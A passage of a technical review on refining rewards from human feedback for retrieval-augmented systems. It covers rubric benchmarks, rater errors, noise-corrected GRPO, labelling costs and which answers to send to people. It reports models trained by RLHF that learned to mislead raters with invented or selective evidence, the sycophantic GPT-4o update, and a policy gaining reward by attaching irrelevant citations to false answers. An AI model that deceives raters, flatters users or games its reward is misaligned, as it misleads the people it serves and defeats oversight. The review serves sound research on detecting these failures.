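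People wrote every criterion in a benchmark by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *ResearchRubrics*. It has 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions. One person drafted a question and its criteria, a second reviewed them and worked through revisions with the first, and a third made a final check. The writers had strong science or technical backgrounds and chose subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in each subject. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for errors:

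score = Σ (weight × verdict) / (sum of the positive weights)

The verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. An invented rubric for the warranty question shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct warranty period | 5 | 0 |
| Cites a page that covers the customer's model | 4 | 0 |
| Explains how to make a claim | 2 | 1 |
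| Presents another model's terms as hers | −5 | 1 |

The bad answer scores (2 − 5) / 11, or about −0.27. An answer that gives the right period and cites the right page, but doesn't explain how to claim, scores 9 / 11, or about 0.82. The verdicts on the bad answer show that it used the wrong router's terms, which a thumbs-down wouldn't, but they don't show whether the right page reached the generator. For that, the rubric needs another criterion, such as "the generator received the warranty page for the customer's model", and the judge needs to see the generator's input.

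Human writers can also include things that the user didn't think to ask for. When Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial research agents, 45% to 50% of failures came from missing unstated requirements or failing to combine information from several sources. No agent met more than 68% of the weighted criteria.

Using a language model to expand human-written criteria can make them worse. The researchers had a model add qualifiers and examples to the criteria, then measured how well an LLM judge's verdicts matched people's, using F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. For one agent's reports, F1 fell from 0.760 to 0.564, whereas including short examples in the human-written criteria raised it from 0.733 to 0.760. The researchers did not train a policy on the criteria, so these results concern only evaluation.

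*LifeSearch* (2026), another benchmark for search agents, has 4,014 criteria that annotators wrote and revised, with finance experts helping on financial tasks. Its guidelines confine unavoidable matters of taste to optional criteria. Annotators also used scores to find criteria to revisit, checking low-scoring tasks for flaws and making overly easy ones stricter. A team could revise a training reward the same way, but *LifeSearch* did this to improve a test.

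Writing criteria for every training question takes a lot of expert work. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead collected expert comparisons of reports and trained a model to write criteria that agree with them. For each of more than 5,000 questions, at least three of 16 experts chose the better of two reports by majority vote. The rubric model then wrote weighted criteria, and an LLM judge used them to score both reports. The reward was +1 if the experts' choice scored higher and −1 otherwise, with smaller signals for correct formatting and for another model's rating of the rubric.

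On new comparisons, rubrics from the trained rubric-writing model matched the experts' choice more often than generic rubrics or those from a model that was only prompted. Research agents trained with the trained model's rubrics as their reward also improved on a public benchmark scored by LLM judges. This is one-off preference labelling, because the experts finished their work before the agents were trained and were not asked to judge the agents' new reports.

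The +1 depends only on which report scores higher. If the experts preferred a report for its careful reasoning and it was also longer, a rubric that rewards length would earn +1 too. Before the experts saw the reports, human reviewers and a model removed those with evident factual errors or disorganised citations and kept the best two. The remaining pairs show fine distinctions between good reports, but they contain little information about obvious mistakes such as quoting the wrong router's warranty.

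### Rating finished sections: CA-RAG

Some systems still use numerical ratings of finished text. *CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) describes a system that drafts data-sharing agreements for health, finance and education. Before searching, the system adds legal requirements to the query for each section so that the retrieved passages are more likely to cover mandatory clauses. An optional module adds human feedback after the system writes a section.

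Domain experts rate sections from 0 to 1, and a reward model learns to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. The policy writes several new versions of each section, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The retrieved passages and the legal requirements stay the same. The module's description doesn't give the number of experts or ratings.

Kumar and colleagues tested the module with four retrieval methods in the three fields, using one language model. Their reliability score gives 70% of the weight to automatic checks of legal content and 30% to similarity with a reference agreement. With the module, the score rose in five of the 12 settings and fell in seven. The largest gain was 5.0%. The largest loss was 5.8%, in finance with the full CA-RAG system, where the score dropped from 0.640 to 0.603. Ordinary variation probably doesn't explain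 that loss, because the standard deviation over three runs in that setting was only 0.008 without the module.

They conclude that the module mainly improved style and did not reliably recover missing clauses. These figures can't confirm that it mainly improved style, because the reliability score doesn't measure style. One would expect an answer-level reward not to recover missing clauses reliably when retrieval never changes.

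Suppose a section needs a clause on sending data abroad, but the retrieved passages contain nothing about it. The policy writes three versions of the section, all without the clause, and each loses the same amount of reward, say 0.3. Their rewards are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and they differ only because of style. Subtracting their average gives advantages of −0.1, 0 and +0.1. Without the penalty, the rewards would be 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the advantages would be the same. Even if the experts noticed the missing clause and marked every version down for it, the policy learns only to write in the style of the third.

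There are two exceptions. If the passages did cover transfers abroad and the first draft left them out, a new version could add the clause and earn a higher reward. The policy could also invent a clause, and a reward model that doesn't check the evidence might reward it. Kumar and colleagues say that the retrieved evidence limits which clauses the module can recover, but they did not test this by changing the evidence during training.

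People labelled the retrieved passages as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. These labels could have corrected the retrieval, but the researchers used them only to evaluate the system. Another option is to generate the competing answers from different documents. In the warranty case, the team could show a person one answer based on the original five pages and another based on a list that includes the seventh page. If the reranker is the policy being trained and the generator stays the same, a preference for "two years" counts in favour of the second list.

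## How reliable the judgements are

Suppose an answer says the customer's router has a one-year warranty but cites the page for a different model. One rater never opens the page. Another reads it but doesn't know that the two model numbers belong to different products. Two more spot the mistake in the warranty but disagree about whether the answer is too long. The customer gives it a thumbs-up because it was quick and polite. If these judgements all feed into the reward, the policy also learns from the ones that missed the mistake.

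Most of the evidence on such problems comes from evaluations of finished RAG answers or from models trained without retrieval. Noise-corrected GRPO, the correction method described later, comes from maths and coding experiments without human raters.

### Raters who do not check the source

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two anonymous language models. Nearly all the models had web search. The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model to see which were associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

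Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant citations 0.27. An answer that leads by one unit on either measure, and is otherwise equal, would win about 57% of the time. The measures are normalised, so one unit is not one citation. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

Voters seem to have rewarded citations without checking them, but the study reports only correlations and doesn't say whether anyone opened the links. Some of the "irrelevant" citations accompanied claims that differed only subtly from the cited page, so even a careful reader might have missed the difference.

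Raters can miss information in a passage even when they have it in front of them. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied judges whom the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had trained for the task in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. Each judge saw a sentence from a RAG answer and the first passage it cited, then chose whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the same pairs.

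On 6,742 pairs from 22 topics, the human judge and GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient than the human in about 31% of pairs and stricter in about 13%. If the human labels were correct, using GPT-4o's labels as the reward would let many unsupported claims pass.

But the human labels were often doubtful. Another person re-judged a sample of the disagreements without relying on either label, and agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original judge in 31%. With three possible labels, random guessing would match each side about 33% of the time. If this person was always right, which is a big assumption, and the sample was typical, the original judges mislabelled at least 30% of all pairs and GPT-4o at least 22%. Across the 537 disagreements sampled in the whole study, this person chose "full support" half the time, while the original judges chose "no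 support" for 47%, so part of the gap in agreement may be because this person was less strict.

Human judges overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes marked full support when the passage offered none. Thakur and colleagues suspect these judges were relying on memory. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of the answer sentence, and it confused police with security specialists.

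GPT-4o did better at ranking whole systems. Its rankings correlated strongly with the human ones (Kendall's τ above 0.79, where 1 means identical order). This is reassuring for a benchmark, where individual errors can average out, but less so for a reward, which scores one answer at a time.

In another part of the study, human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement was 72% on 4,165 pairs, but these came from a different set of 14 topics, so the comparison with 56% isn't controlled. Seeing the label may have helped the judges notice things, or it may have led them to accept GPT-4o's errors. Re-judging the disagreements can't settle this, because it would miss any errors the judges accepted.

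### Raters who lack the time or knowledge

Training can also make wrong answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Judging those answers resembles checking a RAG answer against a long document, although the model did no retrieval. The researchers used PPO with two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general chat preferences.

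They then recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide which of two options was correct. Raters had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The model's accuracy barely changed during training, but the raters' accuracy fell:

| Reward model | Wrong decisions, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
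|---|---|---|
| Fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Fitted to general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The model had learned to choose evidence selectively, invent it, or build consistent arguments for false conclusions. In a separate programming test, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to check each program. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, again with little change in the model's real performance.

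Time pressure probably explains much of the result on passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so finishing one within three minutes would require reading well over 1,000 words a minute. The study can't separate lack of time from lack of skill, and it didn't compare specialists with non-specialists.

There is little evidence on expertise alone. Nakano and colleagues observe that checking facts often requires expertise even with a search engine, and that their raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. Raters need to know less when they judge whether references support an answer, as these raters did, but someone checking the warranty page still has to recognise whether it covers the right router.

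For reward refinement, the increase in raters' errors during training matters more than their initial error rate. A team that measures its raters' accuracy before training may be relying on an outdated figure a few weeks later, because the policy has learned to make the kinds of mistake the raters approve.

### Raters who want different things

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong. Nakano and colleagues gave their raters a paid trial, a video and detailed instructions, but two raters still agreed on only 73% of comparisons, and raters agreed with the researchers on 74%. These figures count it as half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other had a definite preference.

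If every comparison had a right answer, and raters made independent errors at the same rate, the chance that two of them agree would be

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

where a is each rater's accuracy. Agreement of 73% would then imply accuracy of about 84%. But some of the disagreement may come from raters who value brevity, detail or caution differently, and for those comparisons there is no accuracy to calculate.

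Miroyan and colleagues had three experts check 100 votes and found that they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. The margin of error is at least 9 points either way. The researchers don't treat the users as wrong when the experts disagreed, since only the person who asked a question knows what they meant by it. Users tended to prefer longer answers, but less so when they wanted a simple fact. The coefficient for length was 0.156 for those questions, compared with 0.334 overall.

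A team can keep these disagreements out of judgements of fact by asking raters separate questions about fact and preference. Whether the page states a two-year warranty has a right answer, but customers differ on whether they would also like to know how to claim, and a majority vote on that would overrule some of them. GopherCite's raters already judged support and preference separately.

### Users who are satisfied with false answers

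Ratings from real users can train a policy to please them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with people. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, published that May, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that the update's combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal.

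OpenAI's tests before release could have had the same blind spot. They included small trials in which the company looked at users' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy that had learned to please people could do well on all three.

This is a case history, and no one has published a measurement of how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have played a part. The case doesn't involve a RAG experiment either, but the same thing could easily happen to the warranty assistant. A customer told that her broken router is covered will probably be happier than one told that it isn't, regardless of which answer is correct.

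In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help if the customer later made a claim, had it refused and reported the problem, but not if the customer never discovered the problem. An automated estimate of satisfaction, such as the one in *DMA*, has the same limitation unless it also checks the facts.

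### What a majority vote can fix

Several people can judge the same answer, at several times the price. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. When p is 75%, the result is about 84%. A majority of five reaches about 90%.

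Now suppose that the deciding sentence is in a passage that none of the raters opens. Say this happens in one case out of five, and they all get those cases wrong. For each rater to be right 75% of the time overall, they must be right about 94% of the time in the remaining cases. Voting removes nearly all the errors there, but none in the cases where everyone missed the passage:

| Number of raters | Independent errors | Everyone wrong in one case out of five |
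|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |

Adding raters cannot raise the last column above 80%. Treating agreement as a sign of quality would mislead the team further. In this example, two raters who skip the same passages would agree 91% of the time, compared with 62.5% for two raters with independent errors, even though each rater is equally accurate in both cases.

Voting can even increase errors, because it makes a false answer more likely to be approved when most raters find it convincing. In the first row of Wen and colleagues' results, individual raters approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. If every wrong answer had the same chance of approval and raters erred independently, a majority vote of three raters would approve about 37% of wrong answers before training and 72% after. With five raters, the figure after training would be 77%.

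Using several LLM judges instead of people doesn't guarantee independent errors either. When Thakur and colleagues gave disputed pairs to a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, it agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the original human judges.

### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach accepts that individual verdicts are noisy and adjusts the training algorithm. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assume that every answer is truly right (1) or wrong (0), and that the reward sometimes records the opposite. Two numbers describe the errors:

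- ρ⁺, the chance that a wrong answer passes
- ρ⁻, the chance that a right answer fails

The correction turns each recorded reward into

corrected reward = (recorded reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

If ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.1, a pass becomes 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, and a fail becomes −0.2 / 0.7, or about −0.29. A right answer passes 90% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, which is 1. A wrong answer's corrected reward averages 0. The formula gives the true reward on average, although any single verdict may be wrong.

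Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction, because its advantages don't change when every reward in a group is shifted and scaled in the same way. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace its usual divisor with an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They base this estimate on the variance of the corrected rewards, minus the part they expect the errors to have added. They also test Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

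Under Dr.GRPO, the correction increases every advantage by the same factor, because the experiments use one pair of error rates for a whole dataset. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages change from ±0.5 to about ±0.71. If the second answer passed by mistake, it still gets the same advantage as the first. The correction restores the average strength of the training signal, which errors had weakened, without identifying any of the errors. It also makes the reward stronger relative to the KL term, but the paper doesn't compare it with giving the reward more weight.

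The tests began with simulated errors on primary-school maths problems, where a program could check the true answers. The researchers then used existing reward models and estimated their error rates from 20% of the training data, with half of those answers deliberately corrupted. These are some of the Dr.GRPO results:

| Task and source of errors | ρ⁺, ρ⁻ | Policy | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
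|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, simulated | 0.20, 0.30 | Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Maths, simulated | 0.40, 0.50 | Qwen3-0.6B | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Maths, reward model | 0.02, 0.39 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code, reward model | 0.53, 0.23 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code, reward model | 0.53, 0.23 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

With error-free rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% on the maths problems, so the correction recovered only part of the loss.

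The results with ordinary GRPO are harder to trust. One version corrected the rewards but kept the usual division, so by the paper's algebra the correction should have had no effect. With one reward model, however, this version's accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 76.5% without correction. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points in the two tests with reward models. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs, so ordinary variation may account for gains of this size.

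### When the correction fails

The formula is valid only if ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ is less than 1. At 1, right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass, so the verdict carries no information and the formula divides by zero. Above 1, passing is evidence that an answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues' raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training with the first reward model. If both of their error rates were that high, the sum would be 1.17, and the method's basic assumption would fail.

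Estimating the rates requires answers already known to be right or wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues had 747 of each for their maths tests, yet could guarantee only that the scale of the correction was within about 18% to 24% of its true value, depending on the reward model. Their wrong answers were also artificial, made by changing numbers in the maths problems. A reward model or a person may catch these errors more often than the mistakes a trained policy makes.

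Uneven error rates are a bigger problem for RAG. Suppose raters approve 10% of wrong answers that have no citation and 60% of wrong answers that cite an irrelevant page. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall ρ⁺ is 0.35. With a ρ⁻ of 0.1, the correction gives these average rewards:

| Answer | True reward | Chance of passing | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 90% | 1 |
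| Wrong, no citation | 0 | 10% | −0.45 |
| Wrong, irrelevant citation | 0 | 60% | +0.45 |

The policy can gain 0.9 by attaching an irrelevant page to a false answer. As it learns this, the overall false-pass rate climbs from 35% towards 60%, and the original estimate goes out of date. The team could use separate rates for answers with and without citations, but only if it already knows that citations cause the errors. El Mansouri and colleagues leave rates that vary by question or change during training to future work. The method cannot handle differences of preference, because there must be a true answer for it to recover.

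### Checking the judges

Researchers have used versions of several practical checks, but mostly without measuring how much each one helps.

Mixing in questions with known answers shows how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. Nakano and colleagues completed about 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every rater and monitored agreement. Wen and colleagues used warm-up examples and checked their raters' error rates. Neither team tested whether these checks improved the labels. The known cases should include fluent, well-cited wrong answers from the current policy, and they should be replaced as the policy changes. The resulting error rates are only rough estimates. If a rater approves 10 of 50 known bad answers, the estimated false-pass rate is 20%, give or take about 11 points.

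The rating screen can also require people to inspect the cited passage, since the errors in the TREC study show that displaying it isn't enough. A stricter version would have raters highlight the words that support the claim before they can approve it. The claim-by-claim marking in WebGPT was a looser version, since raters could usually skip it, and Nakano and colleagues don't report whether it reduced errors. Highlighting would at least leave a record, so if a rater highlights "one year" on the wrong router's page, a second person can see what went wrong.

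An "uncertain" option keeps a rater's guess from becoming a reward, as long as the team doesn't record "uncertain" as a fail. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence in steps of 25 points, though the payments for the programming task discouraged them from choosing 50%. After the model was trained, raters were often confident about wrong answers, and an "uncertain" option wouldn't catch those errors. Raters can also overuse such options. Nakano and colleagues had a flag for questions that made no sense or shouldn't be answered, but removed it because they felt raters used it too often.

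The test of expert adjudication is the most informative of the four, although the independent judge who re-judged the TREC disagreements was not necessarily a subject expert. It showed that the original human label shouldn't be assumed correct. A team should give its adjudicator the full passage, hide the earlier verdicts and include some cases on which everyone agreed, because only those cases can reveal a passage that nobody read.

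## What the feedback costs and which cases to send to people

Opening the cited page, repeating judgements and hiring adjudicators all make feedback more reliable but take paid time. Most of the figures below come from human evaluations of finished answers, not from training runs. Two experiments tested ways of sending people only some of the cases. One used stored labels in place of people and had no retrieval, and the other used real experts but trained no policy.

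### Minutes and pay

The table below compares WebGPT with six later projects. *ExpertQA* (2023) and *OpenScholar* (2024) had specialists judge answers in their own fields. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) hired professional annotators to check single claims from language models' answers against web pages. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports. *ReportLogic* (2026) had annotators compare pairs of such reports, and *M2-Verify* (2026) recruited people with graduate degrees to check scientific claims.

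| Source | What one person judged | Time and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Two answers with references | About 10 minutes, paid by the hour |
| *ExpertQA* | One answer with its evidence | 13.8 minutes at $15 an hour, or about $3.50 |
| *OpenScholar* | One evaluation of a scientific answer | 5 minutes |
| Niwa and colleagues | One claim, with up to ten pages to consult | 3 minutes, $2.50 |
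| Huang and colleagues | One claim in a research report | At least 25 minutes, including later audits |
| *ReportLogic* | Two research reports | About $28 |
| *M2-Verify* | Scientific claims | About $14 an hour |

WebGPT's 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours at 10 minutes each, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. *DeepFact* used over 400 hours of expert time on 944 claims, an average of more than 25 minutes per claim.

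Hourly rates vary more than you would expect from the kind of work. The $14 and $15 rates are what people earned on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform. Niwa and colleagues' total bill works out to about $50 an hour, which presumably includes the overheads of the company that supplied the annotators.

Their three minutes also cover only one claim. The answers they studied contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking a whole answer would take one annotator about 34 minutes and cost about $28. They used three annotators, which brings the cost to about $85 per answer.

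### Why checking support is slow

A rater can form a preference by reading two answers, but to approve claims, the rater has to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare the wording for each claim. Concluding that the evidence is missing can take even longer. Niwa and colleagues' annotators read the candidate pages in order and stopped when one settled the question. For 29% of claims, no page did, so an annotator following the instructions would have had to read every candidate page.

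The experts for *OpenScholar* took five minutes to score qualities such as coverage, organisation and relevance, much less than 34 minutes. The comparison is only rough because the answers and annotators were different. Preferences aren't always cheap either, since comparing two research reports cost $28.

Reviewers can save time by checking only the claims that directly answer the question. In Niwa and colleagues' data, these made up 25% of all claims, so checking only them would cut the time per answer from 34 minutes to about nine. Reviewers would then miss 180 of the 250 claims that the evidence contradicted (72%), though the 70 they caught would matter most to the person asking.

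Niwa and colleagues also excluded PDFs because documents with dozens of pages would have taken too long to read. A router company that did the same might exclude its warranty terms.

### Repetition, quality control and delay

Repeated judgements can make up most of the cost of feedback. To check the LLM judges in *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, annotators made 3,695 decisions about whether 12 reports met written criteria. Two people made each decision separately, giving about 616 labels per report, and a third person settled disagreements.

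Quality control also takes working time. Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among the real ones. These tests made up 25% of the items, so a team that copies this method pays for four judgements to get three new ones. WebGPT's researchers gave each prospective rater a paid trial of a few hours and checked the work by hand. About half of the data came from five people, so losing one of them could have slowed the project considerably.

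A good interface costs money to build but can repay it. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) describes a system that extracts chemical reactions from papers and draws each one beside the original graphic. Even when people reviewed every result, they saved about 24 minutes per graphic compared with entering the reactions by hand. The system isn't RAG, and much of the saving came from the automatic extraction. Still, a rating screen that opens the cited page at the right passage should also save time, because raters wouldn't have to search for the passage.

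The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Each round of updates in WebGPT's reinforcement learning took several hours, and the researchers stopped training the largest model after 18 rounds. At four hours a round, the run would have taken three days. If raters need a week, their judgements arrive after the run has ended, unless the team pauses training and leaves its computers idle. Hiring more raters for a shorter time would reduce the delay but require more trials and training.

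### A weekly budget

In this invented example, a training run produces 40,000 answers a week, and each takes a person six minutes to judge at $40 an hour, about the US median wage for chemists that the chemistry paper cites. Each judgement costs $4, so reviewing every answer would cost $160,000 and take 4,000 hours a week.

The team instead reviews 400 answers chosen at random and 600 that an automatic rule flags. This takes 100 hours and costs $4,000. Three people could do it in a week, or 13 people in a day. The price depends heavily on how carefully they work:

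| Plan for the 1,000 answers | Weekly cost |
|---|---|
| One judge, six minutes per answer | $4,000 |
| Two judges | $8,000 |
| Two judges, with hidden tests as a quarter of all items | $10,667 |
| One judge, 34 minutes per answer for every claim | $22,667 |

Grading the other 39,000 answers automatically also costs money. The LLM judge in *DRBench Pro* cost $0.27 per report. At that rate, grading 40,000 answers would cost about $10,900, more than twice the basic human budget, though short warranty answers should cost less to grade than research reports.

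Searching for evidence costs more. Huang and colleagues' automatic fact-checker cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. When it checked ten related claims together, the cost fell to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Even at the lower price, an answer with 11 claims would cost $2.31, more than half the price of the six-minute human review. Because the cost of automatic grading depends on the task, it makes sense to run cheap checks on every answer and reserve people and expensive automatic searches for selected ones.

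### Which answers to flag

A team could use four kinds of signal to choose the 600 answers. Each has a blind spot:

| Reason for flagging | An answer it would send to a person | An answer it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model is unsure | One of two answers with almost equal rewards | A false answer that the reward model confidently prefers |
| Automatic graders disagree | "24 months", which exact match rejects and an LLM judge accepts | "One year", if both graders trust the same outdated page |
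| High reward but weak support | "Two years", citing another router's page | A good answer with a low reward |
| High stakes | Advice about an overheating router | A small error that affects thousands of customers |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward difference of 0.1 gives the preferred answer a 52% chance of winning, so the reward model can barely choose. A difference of 3 gives 95%. If the reward model has learned to favour any citation, a false answer with an irrelevant citation could easily lead by 3 and never reach a person. Uncertainty also picks out pairs of equally good answers, where a judgement is worth little. (Other methods choose the pairs whose comparison would teach the reward model most.)

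The chemistry project used this type of rule with real reviewers. They checked the reactions that an automatic scorer rated as medium or low confidence and accepted the high-confidence ones unchanged, so any errors in those remained.

Looking for disagreement between graders misses errors when the graders share a weakness. Two LLM judges may agree with each other, as they often did in the TREC support study, so few cases are flagged and the grades seem more reliable than they are. Pairing an LLM judge with a different kind of check, such as a rule that compares model numbers, would probably catch more errors.

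The third signal targets reward hacking most directly, but it needs a support checker that can detect bad citations. It also can't detect a false claim that an outdated source fully supports. High-stakes rules require someone to list the dangerous topics in advance, and a customer who asks whether her router should smell hot may use none of the listed words.

The random answers show how much these rules miss. Suppose people find 240 bad answers among the 600 flagged ones and 20 among the 400 random ones. The random sample implies that the week's output contains about 2,000 bad answers, give or take 850, so the flags found only about 12% of them. Without that sample, the team couldn't tell whether the flags had caught nearly all the bad answers or only a small share.

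The random sample must also continue throughout training. If people correct only flagged answers, the policy gets no correction for mistakes the flags miss, and those mistakes can become more common. But a sample of 400 answers is too small to catch rare failures reliably. If one answer in 1,000 gives dangerous advice, 40 such answers appear each week, but the sample has a 67% chance of containing none of them. High-stakes flags are therefore still necessary even when the sample shows no failures.

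### Sending only the likely errors

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested having a language model label everything and people correct selected labels. Their two tasks, choosing the better chat response and choosing the better summary of a Reddit post, did not involve retrieval.

GPT-4o first chose the better response in each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They then calculated, for every pair,

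gap = r(response GPT-4o chose) − r(response GPT-4o rejected)

A large positive gap means the reward model's scores match the label. If the gap is negative, the scores contradict the label even though the model learned from it, which suggests that the label conflicts with the general pattern. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people start labelling at the edge of that group. The next reward model learns from the human labels and from the machine labels with large positive gaps, and the cycle repeats.

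On separate test comparisons of chat responses, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. For summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. The researchers then used the reward models to relabel the full datasets and trained policies on them with DPO. This table shows how often an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the result to the model before that training:

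| Labels used | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs to label clearly helped more than picking them at random. The saving of 93% to 94% is less certain, because the experiments used labels already stored in the datasets instead of live annotators. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% for chat and 20% for summaries. They did this to remove human errors, and policies trained on the resulting labels did perform better. But the reversals also made the simulated annotator agree with a reward model, which probably made its preferences easier to learn from a few examples than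 those of real raters, whose labels would be noisier.

Even 6% is a lot of work on a large dataset. The chat data had 161,000 pairs, so 6% is about 9,700 judgements. At $4 each, they would cost nearly $39,000, compared with $644,000 for the whole set.

The human labels also needed extra weight, because a few corrections can get lost among thousands of wrong labels. The full method repeats the human labels in the training data and leaves out doubtful machine labels. In a test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, it raised accuracy on chat from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Without those two steps, it reached only 75.8%. People judge the same stored responses in every round, so the results don't show how well the method would find new errors in a changing policy.

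### Sending disputes to experts

In *DeepFact*, human experts checked cited material. They first judged the claims alone and were right on 60.8% of 143 hidden tests. In three later rounds, increasingly capable AI verifiers checked the claims, and the experts reviewed cases where a verifier disagreed with the current verdict. Accuracy rose to 90.9%.

The number of claims needing expert work fell from 621 in the first pass to 361, 247 and 182. All three later rounds together took about half as much expert time as the first. Huang and colleagues also replayed the recorded decisions to estimate what would have happened if experts had reviewed only some disputes:

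| Share of disputes reviewed | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

After three rounds, reviewing 75% of the disputes instead of all of them makes a difference of only two test claims. A team with time for several rounds could skip some disputes, but a team that needs good labels quickly would lose more by skipping them.

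These results don't prove that people can skip the undisputed claims, because the experts had already judged every claim once. The tests were also unusual because the researchers had deliberately falsified 120 of the 143 claims, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. In figures that match the first audit round, the expert and the verifier were both wrong on 11.2% of the tests, and the expert's verdict stayed wrong. Reviewing only disputed claims would miss errors where both give the same wrong verdict.

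### Asking for help during retrieval

A system could also consult a person before it writes an answer. Xu, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) present *RAGOps*, a framework for operating RAG systems in which experts are another source the retriever can call on. They say it is a major challenge to decide when an expert is needed. They suggest consulting one for critical information, unusual questions, closely ranked results and steps where the AI is very uncertain, but they don't test a rule for choosing among these cases.

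In the warranty example, the reranker passes along its top five pages but ranks the right one seventh. A rule that sends close rankings to a person to decide would send this case if the fifth and seventh pages scored 0.71 and 0.70, but not if they scored 0.90 and 0.40, even though the ranking is just as wrong.

*RAGOps* also describes a tax assistant whose users can challenge an answer and have experts review it. These reviews would catch errors that tax professionals recognise but, like a thumbs-down, would miss those that users never notice. An expert's choice of page corrects only the current answer unless the team saves it and uses it to correct the reranker's reward.

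## Turning corrections into a new reward

Suppose an expert marks down an answer for citing the wrong router's warranty page. If the team saves that verdict, it can use it to change the reward in several ways. The experiments on changing a reward described here were done outside RAG, and most used a program or a stronger language model instead of human judges. The main tests of storing feedback, described near the end, used RAG systems.

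### Four kinds of change

| Change | Which unseen answers it affects | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite one score | None directly | Training signals for other answers in the same group |
| Change a rule or weight | Every answer the rule or weight applies to | Good answers with the same feature |
| Refit the reward model | Any answer the model treats as similar | Scores that were already right |
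| Keep the proxy reward and learn a correction | Any answer the correction treats as similar | Good answers that resemble a penalised one |

Because an overwritten score affects only one batch, the saved verdict is more useful as data for the other three methods.

### Changing a rule or a weight

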